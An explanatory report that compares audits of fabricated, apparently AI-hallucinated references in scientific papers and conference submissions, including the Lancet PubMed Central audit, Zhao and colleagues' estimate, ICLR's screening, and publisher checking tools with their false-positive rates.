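Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or had made heavy use of AI. That would suggest wider carelessness in some of them, although AI-text detectors make mistakes and a paper written with a chatbot can still report a sound experiment. GPTZero's scan covered only references and signs of AI writing, so it can't show whether the research itself was careless. A better test would be to try to reproduce the results of the 53 affected papers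 and of 53 similar ones without false references.

The board's argument is strongest for a proof or experiment that does not depend on the false reference, and much weaker for a literature review or a paper that takes a method or number from the supposed source.

### The first counts from 2026

Bienz and colleagues expected wholly invented references to disappear as models improved, after failing to make ChatGPT 5 produce one. The first counts from 2026 do not yet show them disappearing.

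In final checks on papers accepted for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. A program flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed them by hand. ACL withdrew its acceptance of these papers and later required them to go through the normal resubmission process.

ACL's statement does not give the total number of accepted papers. Sakai and colleagues found 32 affected papers among the 3,086 main and Findings papers at the 2025 conference (1.0%). If the 2026 conference accepted about as many, 100 papers would be just over 3%. Some of that increase may come from a more thorough search, since Sakai and colleagues looked mainly at references to ACL and arXiv papers. Their study appeared in the ACL 2026 proceedings.

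Fabricated references at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 to 17. The number of papers containing them rose less steeply, from 3 to 7, according to *Testing Our Foundations*, and that increase could partly be due to chance.

Future counts of published papers with false references will be harder to interpret. ACL removed its affected papers before publication, and ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, rejected submissions after its chairs confirmed hallucinated references. The rate among published papers could therefore fall even if authors submit as many false references as before.

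### Comparing the rates with *Nature*'s 1.6%

*Nature* cites the 2.6% from the language-technology conferences and the 2–6% from the supercomputing conferences as background to its own count, but the studies did not all count the same thing.

| Count | Publications from 2025 | What counts | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | Five publishers, many fields | Work that manual checks could not find | 1.6% |
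| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology | No matching work, or at least two important details wrong | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing | No matching work, or a rephrased title | Just under 2% to nearly 6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | Untraceable work or badly wrong title | 1.6% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS | Invented works and AI-like changes to real ones | 1.1% |
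| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | At least two references with no matching work or largely wrong authors | About 5% |

The results clearly depend on definition and method. The two NeurIPS rates are for the same year, yet one is more than four times the other. There is a similar gap for USENIX Security. Xu and colleagues, who searched by title, found only 11 affected papers among the 1,915 from 2020 to 2025. At a rate of one in twenty, the 438 papers from 2025 alone would include about 22. Much of the difference probably comes from references that pair a real title with the wrong authors, which a title search misses.

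The effect of the field is less clear. Over the six years, Xu and colleagues found nearly the same rate at AI conferences (1.08%) as at security conferences (1.01%). In 2025, their rate for all eight conferences was 1.61%, almost identical to *Nature*'s. But about a fifth of the affected papers over the six years had only garbled references to real works. If that share held in 2025, the share of papers citing untraceable works would be about 1.3%, slightly below *Nature*'s.

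The language-technology conferences offer better evidence that computer science has a higher rate. Sakai and colleagues used a looser rule than *Nature*, but their title search had already removed most of the real works with false authors, so the looser rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 2.6% and 1.6%.

Timing explains part of the difference between language technology and the wider literature. *Nature* sampled evenly across 2025, while more than half of the affected conference papers came from EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. Without EMNLP, the 2025 rate for language technology is 1.9%. *Nature*'s rate is also a minimum, so the true difference could be even smaller.

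## Two audits of 2.5 million papers each

The conference counts come from a few fields where researchers took up AI early. In May 2026, two teams published much broader audits, of about 2.5 million papers each, but their results seem to conflict. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 8,140 in August 2025 alone, in papers from the repository that Topaz's team used.

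### How the Lancet audit worked

*Fabricated citations*, a three-page letter to *The Lancet*, describes the Columbia team's audit of the 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. These papers contain 125.6 million references. PubMed Central stores the papers as structured files with each reference marked, so the team's program avoided the errors that come from reading PDFs.

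1. The program kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each article it lists. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), 97.1 million references had one. The other 23%, about 28.5 million, went unchecked.
2. It looked up each identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared the record with the details in the reference.
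3. Where the two disagreed, a series of filters removed harmless cases. A language model helped to recognise differences such as informally shortened titles.
4. The program searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. If it found the work, only the identifier was wrong. If no database had it, the program classed the reference as fabricated.

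A reference might name an article on knee surgery but carry the identifier of an article on asthma. If Google Scholar lists the knee surgery article, the article is real and only the identifier is wrong. If none of the four databases lists it, the reference counts as fabricated.

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. If the program had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the references it checked, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references it reported.

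The team tested the system on 500 records, with independent people checking its results, and reported a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it classed as fabricated really were. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 would be something else, such as real works missing from the databases.

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the test did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. To measure recall, people would have had to review references that the system had accepted or never checked.

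Reports give different totals for the fabricated references. *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the announcement by Topaz's school, Columbia Nursing, gives 4,046 in 2,810 papers, as do CIDRAP and Badalova and Mayr. Retraction Watch printed 4,406, almost certainly by swapping two digits.

### A tenfold rise

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458. For early 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate.

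The "12-fold" rise in many headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which Tay distinguishes from the share of papers affected. This number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. It grew faster than the share of affected papers because the average number of fabricated references in each affected paper also rose, from 1.1 in 2023 to roughly 1.6 in early 2026.

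Most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In the worst example, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal on ways of connecting the ureters to the bowel, 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. All 18 fitted this narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024.

In another case, the same two people were core authors of 11 papers that one surgical journal published in 2025. These papers contained 15 fabricated references on gene-editing tests, AI-designed vaccines and gut bacteria. The Columbia team saw this as a possible sign of a paper mill, since few researchers work on so many unrelated subjects.

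Review articles had a higher rate than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. 林 presents these as numbers of fabricated references, but that can't be right, because 4,046 references in 2.47 million papers is already 16.4 per 10,000 overall. The figures do fit the share of papers affected, which is 11.4 per 10,000 overall, so about one review in 600 was affected, compared with one in 940 other papers.

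Topaz attributed the difference to reviews' longer reference lists and to researchers turning to AI most often when they have to find and summarise many papers. The longer lists could explain all of the difference if reviews cite at least 1.6 times as many works as other papers, which is likely. In that case, any single reference in a review is no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper. But systematic reviews and clinical guidelines build on these articles, so a false reference in one can do more harm.

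The team reports on the audit's website that one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. Topaz would not name the publisher to Retraction Watch, but said the problem was concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. The audit covered only open-access papers, as a reader pointed out in the comments, so it can't show whether subscription journals do better.

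### Two objections

Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". In her view, confidence in the result depends on how the team designed the AI system, tested it and corrected errors, and on whether others could repeat the work.

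This is a fair criticism, especially of the filters. The 500-record test gives some assurance about the references the system classed as fabricated, but none about those the language model dismissed as harmless. If the filters excluded too many references, the true number of fabrications could be much higher, and the precision would still be 91%.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics and research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it treats all references alike. Some references serve almost as data, such as those that supply a measurement or a method, while others only support a general remark in the introduction. Topaz accepts this distinction for retraction, but the audit did not sort references by importance.

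Hosseini's criticism limits what readers can infer from the count about the affected papers, but it doesn't make the count wrong, since a reference to a non-existent work is fabricated wherever it appears. Hosseini also considers AI-suggested references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

### An estimate that judges no single reference

Zhao and colleagues judged no single reference. They estimated the total from the rise in unmatched references since ChatGPT became public.

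They used papers from January 2020 to August 2025 in four repositories. Three hold preprints and working papers: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv for the life sciences; and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth was PubMed Central, from which they drew a random 10% of recent open-access journal papers, excluding preprints. The papers contained 111 million references in total.

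Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain their matching rules in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They dropped the 18.2% of references that had no title. A program then searched a combined copy of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for the titles of the rest. It accepted a match if the title had up to three wrong characters, a slightly larger difference in proportion to its length, or an added or missing subtitle. This matched 95.1% of the references.

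A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed non-scholarly items, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles that had been misread. After another search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.

The program looked for these in Google Scholar. If Google Scholar's only record of a title was built from reference lists, the program required the title to appear at least three times. A single appearance could come from the paper being checked, and this risk is growing as such records multiply. However, the program would also accept a non-existent work that was cited often enough.

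Some real works failed every step, and they did so before ChatGPT too, so Zhao and colleagues took the failure rate in November 2022 as their baseline. In simplified form, their estimate for a later month is:

hallucinated references = references that month × (unmatched rate that month − unmatched rate in November 2022)

As an invented example, suppose that 5 references in 1,000 were unmatched in November 2022 and 8 in 1,000 are unmatched now. In a month with a million references, 8,000 would be unmatched. The method counts 5,000 of these as ordinary failures and 3,000 as hallucinated, but it can't identify the hallucinated ones.

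The full calculation compares references to the same journal or other venue over time, so that a shift towards citing obscure journals, which the databases cover badly, doesn't look like a rise in hallucination. Zhao and colleagues also left out references to venues that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many of the failures involved non-English journals. This removes false alarms, but also any reference to a journal that a chatbot made up.

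The design depends on the ordinary failure rate staying the same after 2022. If databases became slower to add new articles, for instance, the audit would miscount the extra failures as hallucinations. PubMed Central papers contain about 3 million references a month, so a rise of even 0.05 percentage points in that rate would add about 1,500 to the monthly estimate.

### The estimates for each repository

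| Repository | Papers examined | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number must refer to the whole open-access collection, because the sample contained only about 280,000 references in an average month, and 0.27% of these is about 760. SSRN has by far the highest rate but a small total, which implies that only about 40,000 of its references that month were suitable for checking.

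Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four repositories gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Their data ended in August, so they projected the last four months by fitting an exponential growth curve. Their assumption of further growth was reasonable, since the Lancet audit, which continued into 2026, found its highest rate of 2025 in the fourth quarter.

That total is close to *Nature*'s projection of more than 110,000, but *Nature* projected the number of affected publications in the whole literature, while Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of fabricated references in only part of it.

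Zhao and colleagues also conclude that hallucinated references are spread thinly over many papers whose other references are mostly sound, rather than concentrated in a few bad papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

This is convincing for PubMed Central but less so for SSRN, where the lightly affected share rose by 7.4 percentage points and the heavily affected share by 2.0. If a typical paper has 50 references, each heavily affected paper has at least 25 unmatched ones and each lightly affected paper has at most five. The heavily affected papers, though fewer, would therefore account for more of the increase in unmatched references.

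To test the connection with AI, Zhao and colleagues ran Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, on about 127,000 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had higher rates of hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Individual papers showed the same pattern.

A correlation of 0.44 is moderate and accounts for about a fifth of the differences between subfields. Authors who used a chatbot to polish an abstract may not have gotten their references from it, and detectors make mistakes. But neither problem explains why papers with more signs of AI writing should have more untraceable references, so the result supports AI as a major cause.

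### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with papers from the same field and month that had none. They couldn't tell which unmatched references were hallucinated, so they gave each a probability. If ordinary matching failures and the excess since 2022 each accounted for half of the unmatched references in a period, that probability was 50%.

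In arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% less by the end of 2022 than last authors on comparison papers. The difference was 63% in bioRxiv, 73% in SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of hallucinated references than those by large teams. Inexperienced authors may be less able to spot a false title, and a small team has fewer people to check it.

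By 2025, these less experienced authors had almost caught up. In SSRN, their output grew about three times as much as the comparison group's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help such researchers produce many inaccurate papers. But people starting their careers in 2022 would have published more by 2025 anyway, while established researchers had less room to grow. The comparison matched papers by field and date but didn't match authors by career stage, so it can't separate the effect of AI from ordinary career growth.

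Hallucinated references disproportionately credit prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues linked the names in arXiv reference lists to real author profiles. Names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely to match a profile, so some are probably invented. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Men's names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points.

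This fits how language models write references, since famous names are likely continuations. The invented author lists were also shorter than real ones, and they less often followed the custom in many fields of listing a more senior researcher last.

Real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If the pattern holds, AI literature searches may be shifting credit towards those authors through references that nobody would think to question. Another possible explanation is that the researchers who wrote the affected papers know the famous papers in their field better than the rest.

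### Why the rise began in mid-2024

Both audits found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT became public. In the Lancet audit, the rate was flat throughout 2023. Other counts also show a late rise. *Testing Our Foundations*, which covered five years, confirmed fabricated references only in papers from 2025 and 2026. Those in 2025 papers came from five publication venues, and seven of them were in one paper.

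The Columbia team points to the delay in publishing. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with AI would appear in large numbers only later. But even with a 200-day delay, a paper submitted in January 2023 would have appeared by that August, so the delay can explain only part of the wait.

Preprints provide a better test because they go online soon after submission. If the journals' delay were the main cause, the rise should have appeared in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN many months before PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest growth at around the same time in all four.

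The Columbia team mentions two other possible explanations, paper mills and changes in what PubMed Central indexes. Indexing changes can't affect arXiv, and paper mills are unlikely to have caused the parallel rise in preprints because they mostly sell authorship of journal papers. Paper mills may still have added to the journal figures.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools changed. In early 2023, researchers mainly used chatbots to improve their writing, whereas later products could search the web and assemble references automatically. Some evidence goes against this explanation, because tools that retrieve real papers invent far fewer references. Tay checked 50 references from each of two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found no fabricated ones. The test was small and informal, but its result agrees with earlier work on similar tools.

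It seems more likely that researchers gradually became comfortable asking ordinary chatbots for references, or for whole paragraphs that contained them. Nobody appears to have measured this change directly.

The latest data may show the rise slowing. The Lancet audit's rate for early 2026 was only 11% higher than in the previous quarter, after growing more than twelvefold since 2023. But the 2026 figure covers just seven weeks, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

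### Why the counts disagree

*Nature* found at least one invalid reference in 1.6% of its sample from 2025. The Lancet audit's rate for that year was 0.22%, about a seventh as high. The two large audits differ even more. The Lancet audit's rate for late 2025 implies about 340 fabricated references in an average month of PubMed Central papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August.

The table lists these figures with the other counts. Zhao and colleagues report the increase from the period before ChatGPT, so their figures for papers are in percentage points.

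| Count | Material | Affected papers | Affected references |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | Five publishers, 2025 | 1.6% | Not counted |
| Lancet audit | PubMed Central, 2025 | 0.22% | About 0.01% (late 2025) |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, to August 2025 | Up about 2 points or more | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, to August 2025 | Up at least 3.7 points | 0.39% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | Not counted |
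| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% | Not compared here |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 arXiv surveys, September 2025 to January 2026 | 8% | 0.14% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education, since 2021 | 14 papers | 0.03% |

Counting papers gives a much higher percentage than counting references. Of the 50 surveys, 4 (8%) contained fabricated references, but only 13 of their 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated. The surveys had about 186 references each, so each had many chances to include a fabricated one. The unit can't explain the disagreements here, though, because *Nature* and the Lancet audit both counted papers in their 1.6% and 0.22%, and the figures of 340 and 8,140 are both numbers of references.

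*Nature*'s sample included computer science and the social sciences, where Zhao and colleagues found higher rates than in medicine. This probably explains some of the difference from the Lancet audit. It explains almost none of the difference between the two large audits, because both used open-access papers from PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues found the share of affected papers there rose by about 2 percentage points or more, close to *Nature*'s 1.6%.

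Zhao and colleagues subtracted the ordinary failure rate as a baseline, but the Lancet audit did not. This difference should make Zhao's estimate the lower of the two, so it can't explain why Zhao's estimate is so much higher.

An unstable baseline could still have inflated the estimate. A PubMed Central paper has about 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers. If only two or three papers in 100 were newly affected, each would average about five to seven. That seems high, because most of the newly affected papers had no more than a tenth of their references unmatched. Some of the 8,140 may therefore be ordinary matching failures. But even if three-quarters were, about 2,000 would remain, six times the Lancet audit's monthly figure.

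The Lancet audit filtered its flagged references strictly and may have discarded some fabricated ones, but without a measure of recall nobody knows how many. To explain the whole gap with Zhao and colleagues' result, the filters would have had to remove more than nine in ten fabricated references, which seems too many for filters meant to catch shortened titles and similar differences.

Loose methods can produce errors of this size. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* traces its original rate of 17% partly to a program that copied extra text into DOIs, which made working identifiers look invented. Its author was able to trace 731 of the supposed phantom citations to the papers' source files, and found that 652 led to the cited work and none was fabricated. The same problem is less likely to have inflated Zhao's figure for PubMed Central, because those references come from structured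 files and subtracting the pre-ChatGPT rate removes any error that was equally common then.

The corrected rate of 0.14%, based on a manual review of the doubtful references, is also much closer to Zhao's estimates than to the Lancet audit's 0.01%. But 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers, so the rate is uncertain.

Searching by title also misses some fabrications. In the first automated pass over the 50 surveys, eight of the 13 fabricated references had titles that partly matched real works. Two carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so checking the identifier would have seemed to confirm them. Zhao and colleagues' audit and the Lancet audit would both miss a reference with a real title and invented authors.

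The best explanation is that the Lancet audit began by leaving out every reference without a PubMed identifier. The number left out is not enough by itself, because if fabricated references were equally common in the unchecked 23%, including them would raise the total by only about 30%.

But they are probably much more common there. The reader who commented under Retraction Watch's report argued that authors seldom supply PubMed identifiers, and that publishers or PubMed Central usually add them by matching the reference to an existing article. An invented reference has no article to match, so it gets an identifier only if the matching program makes a mistake or the author supplied a wrong number. If so, the audit mainly found the unusual fabrications that had been given another article's identifier.

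The same reader searched for reference entries that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One, in a materials-science journal, had at least nine apparently invented references with DOIs that did not work. The article is not in PubMed Central, so the audit could not have included it, but a check based on working identifiers would miss references like these.

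Missing PubMed identifiers would explain the Lancet audit's difference from *Nature* if about six in seven affected papers had no fabricated reference with an identifier, which is quite plausible. They would fully explain the difference from Zhao's estimate if about 96% of fabricated references lacked one. That is possible, but the gap probably also reflects some fabrications that the Lancet audit discarded and some ordinary failures in Zhao's estimate.

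Badalova and Mayr say instead that the Lancet audit kept references with either a DOI or a PubMed identifier. If so, it would have left out fewer fabricated references, since language models often supply DOIs. But HealthDay, Practical Neurology and Tay all say that the checked references had PubMed identifiers.

The Lancet audit is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total. The rise it found is informative as long as the share of fabricated references that receive an identifier stayed about the same. Projecting from its 2025 rate gives 15,000 affected publications, which is a minimum rather than a serious alternative to *Nature*'s 110,000.

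Zhao and colleagues could easily test the missing-identifier explanation, because their PubMed Central sample includes references with and without PubMed identifiers. They could calculate the rise in unmatched references separately for each group. If nearly all of the rise is among references without identifiers, the two audits agree. Otherwise, someone would need to recheck the Columbia team's filters or Zhao's baseline.

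## How publishers and conferences screen submissions

Both audits covered papers that were already public. A journal or conference can check for fabricated references while it can still reject the manuscript. It can also ask the author for a copy of the cited work, which an outside auditor can rarely do.

### From file to decision

To check a manuscript's references, a program takes the file, usually a PDF or a Word document, finds the reference list and splits it into separate entries. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools and found that inaccurate extraction from PDFs was one of the common problems. One of the tools, HalRef, is designed for papers in the two-column layout of the ACL conferences.

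The program then parses each entry into authors, title, journal, year and so on. Journals format references in many ways, and Naddaf and Quill write that this caused some of the false alarms in *Nature*'s own analysis. Some physics and chemistry journals leave out article titles, so the program has to look up their references by journal, volume and page instead.

Next, the program searches one or more databases for each work and flags the entry if the best match isn't close enough. The results depend heavily on which databases it searches. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP (an index of computer science publications), so it can't confirm most medical articles.

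A person then looks for the flagged works, much as *Nature*'s team did. If the search fails, an editor can write to the author. An honest author can often quickly send a link or a scan, even for an old book chapter that no database lists. The editor then accepts a correction, asks for a revision or rejects the manuscript.

Retraction Watch reports that Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run the automated part of screening before peer review. That would spare reviewers from reading manuscripts that will fail the check. But authors also add references while revising, often because a reviewer asked for them, and an early check can't cover those.

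At *The Lancet*, software screens new submissions for duplicated text and for references that it can't verify in databases, and the editors make further checks during the review. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor who leads research integrity for the Lancet journals, described this process to 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*.

The ACL conference ran its final check after accepting papers. According to ACL, the organisers could then use an automated system because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Reviewers had already noticed many non-existent references in other submissions, and the organisers rejected those submissions, but the papers caught in the final check had all passed peer review.

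### What the screens have found

Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the Taylor & Francis journal *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Johnston uses iThenticate, a plagiarism detector that compares a manuscript with a large collection of published text.

Johnston uses iThenticate, a plagiarism detector, to look for references with unusual or partial matches, and then checks those works by hand. Other papers have usually cited a genuine work, so iThenticate finds the whole entry in their reference lists. An invented entry tends to match only in pieces, such as the authors' names in one place and half the title in another. This method would also flag a real work that nobody has cited before and miss a fake one that several papers have already cited.

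Johnston's 25% is the highest rate in these accounts, but it comes from one journal in one month. With only about 100 submissions, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from roughly 17% to 34%. The subject may also matter, since the share of hallucinated references in Zhao and colleagues' audit was highest in SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

The publisher Frontiers has its own AI tool that checks for irrelevant, retracted and hallucinated references. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at Frontiers, said the tool flags around 5% of manuscripts and that some of the flagged references turn out to be fine. The share of Frontiers manuscripts with fabricated references is therefore probably below 5%, unless the tool misses a lot of them.

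IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's Veracity on submissions to all the journals it owns. Eggleton wrote in July 2026 that IOP runs its submission checks through Alchemist Review, which Grounded AI helped to develop, so the Veracity check probably runs inside that product. Staff verify the results and consider whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the errors look careless or deliberate. IOP does not seem to have published a rate.

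### ICLR 2026

The AI conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Its policy required authors to disclose their use of language models and made them responsible for whatever the models produced.

The company GPTZero began scanning the submissions while they were under review. In the first 300, it found more than 50 hallucinated references that reviewers had missed. One of the affected submissions GPTZero listed had an average review score of 8, which is high for ICLR. The company then worked with the conference's programme chairs. Its staff told Naddaf and Quill that they screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for a manual check.

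According to ICLR, area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, examined the flagged references first. The programme chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. They counted a reference as hallucinated if the work did not exist or if the entry had "egregiously incorrect" details. They rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let the authors appeal.

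The 9,000 flagged references were 1.3% of those screened. The chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, which is about 5% of submissions and implies an average of nine flags in each. If the flags had been spread randomly across all submissions, they would have appeared in about 7,000 manuscripts. They may have been concentrated in a few carelessly prepared papers, or in papers whose reference lists the program misread. The chairs may also have counted manuscripts only after someone had removed the obvious false alarms.

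The chairs declined to say how many papers they rejected for this reason. They rejected 779 submissions without a full decision for all procedural and content violations combined, so the number is at most 779. At least about 220 of the 1,000 flagged manuscripts must therefore have been cleared or withdrawn.

Checking 9,000 references by hand would take one person 750 hours, assuming five minutes per reference, and the chairs had them checked more than once. A conference can find volunteers for this work once a year, but a large publisher would need people to do it every week.

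### What the large publishers do

All five publishers in *Nature*'s sample said in April 2026 that they check references, but these checks can range from a copy editor fixing typos to an automated search for every cited work. The publishers seem to have announced few new tools for finding fabricated references since then. Most of what is known about their checks comes from their answers to journalists.

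Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch in May that it was investing in "technology, specialist staff and processes" to catch problem references. If a manuscript contains worrying references, the publisher returns it to its authors. It usually rejects the manuscript if these references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously damage the work. Johnston is stricter and does not let authors caught with a hallucinated reference resubmit the work to her journal.

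Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references, but it was less definite about how it looks for them. In March 2026, its research-integrity director, Chris Graf, told Retraction Watch that hallucinated references were an area it was "actively exploring". The publisher had launched a tool in April 2025 to detect irrelevant references, such as a paper on crop yields cited in a study of heart surgery. That tool doesn't fill the gap, because an invented reference can be relevant to the paper that cites it, so detecting it requires a different test.

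Knowledgespeak reports that Springer Nature's AI tools identified about 25,000 papers with problems that included manipulated images, fabricated text and fake references. This suggests that Springer Nature already uses some automated detection of fake references. The total covers every kind of problem, so the share of papers with fake references is unclear.

Elsevier announced in March 2026 that it had extended a screening tool called Check Integrity to nearly 2,000 journals. The tool flags possible problems for specialist analysts, who decide what to do. *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026) gives unauthorised changes of authorship and editors' conflicts of interest as examples of what the tool detects. The announcement does not mention fabricated references, so it is not evidence that those journals look for them. *The Lancet*, which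 Elsevier owns, does look for them. Kleinert told 林 that the journal rejects a paper with inappropriate hallucinated references even if the editors had initially accepted it, and that it may contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread.

The table separates checks that publishers have in use from those they have only described as plans or left unclear.

| Publisher | In use | Planned or unclear | If a submission fails |
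|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Check Integrity at nearly 2,000 journals; reference screening at *The Lancet* | Whether Check Integrity looks for fabricated references | *The Lancet* rejects it, even after initial acceptance |
| Sage | Reference checks of an unspecified kind | Whether it searches for every work automatically | Rejection, or revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
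| Springer Nature | A tool for irrelevant references; some detection of fake ones | How it detects fake references, and at which journals | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Reference checks, some of them by individual editors | New technology and specialist staff | Return to the author, or rejection in worse cases |
| Wiley | Reference checks of an unspecified kind | Whether it searches for every work automatically | Minor issues may go back to the author |
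| PLOS | No system-wide check announced | "Exploring options" for one | Not stated |
| Frontiers | Its own AI tool | – | Not stated |
| IOP Publishing | Veracity on all its own journals | – | Staff judge each case |

Publishers also share some screening services. The best known is the Integrity Hub, run by STM, a trade association of academic publishers. According to STM (2026), as of September 2025 more than 50 publishers used the Hub to screen 200,000 papers a month. It combined 20 independent tools and stopped about 1,000 submissions a month, or 0.5%, for suspected paper-mill activity. STM names only a few of the tools and does not list a check that cited works exist, so using the Hub does not show that a publisher runs such a check.

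Vendors are trying to sell such checks. Molecular Connections (2026), for instance, promotes reference validation as part of Integrity Manager, its product for publishers. Knowledgespeak reports that a smaller publisher, the Beilstein-Institut, is adding Veracity to its editorial process.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a tool has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of genuine references as suspect, and that each mistake is independent of the others. A paper with 40 genuine references would then have a 33% chance of receiving at least one flag (1 − 0.99^40). With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance would fall to 4%.

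The table applies these rates to a hypothetical publisher with 10,000 manuscripts, each with 40 references. Of these manuscripts, 200 contain one fabricated reference each, and the tool finds 180 of the fabricated references.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine references flagged | 4,000 | 400 |
| Sound manuscripts with a flag | 3,240 | 380 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4% | 31% |
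| Checking time at five minutes per flag | 350 hours | 48 hours |

At the higher rate, staff would find one fabricated reference for every 23 they looked up. People doing such work are likely to become careless and may dismiss the fabricated one. An editor who skipped the manual check and queried every flagged manuscript would write to about a third of all honest authors.

The systems that publishers and conferences use seem to do better than this. GPTZero flagged 1.3% of ICLR's references, including the fabricated ones, so its false-positive rate must have been lower. If Frontiers manuscripts have 40 references on average, a false-positive rate of 0.13% per reference would be enough to flag 5% of manuscripts, even if every flagged manuscript had only real references. Frontiers may have a very accurate tool, or it may flag a manuscript only when several references look wrong.

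Publishers can easily reduce false alarms by acting only on papers with several suspect references. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, only 6% of papers with 40 genuine references would have two or more flags, and fewer than 1% would have three or more. But publishers would miss many real cases, since about two-fifths of the affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found had only one flag.

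False positives fall on some authors far more than others, but these calculations treat them as random. ICLR's chairs said that their system had a "significant false positive rate" and gave the example of an author who translates a non-English title into English. A historian who cites thirty Japanese books by their translated titles could get thirty flags, while an author who cites only recent English-language journal articles might never get one. Requiring two or three flags would not help the historian.

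Google Scholar links can fail even for a short, careful reference list. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report tried the links that *The Lancet*'s website provides for the ten references in the letter by Topaz and colleagues, and two led to no matching article.

Some readers proposed that journals require a DOI or other permanent link for every reference. This would make matching easier and save editors time, but a working DOI does not prove that a reference is genuine, so the screening program would still have to compare the reference with the DOI's record.

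### Tests of the tools

Badalova and Mayr's test is the main independent comparison of publicly available tools. All five tools wrongly flagged many sound references, as the earlier table showed. They differed in where they searched and in how many of the 33 problem references they missed. The last column estimates how many false alarms each tool would raise in a paper with 40 sound references, based on its results in the test.

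| Tool | Main sources searched | Problem references missed (of 33) | Expected false alarms in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 2 | 19 |
| HalluCiteChecker | ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 15 | 11 |
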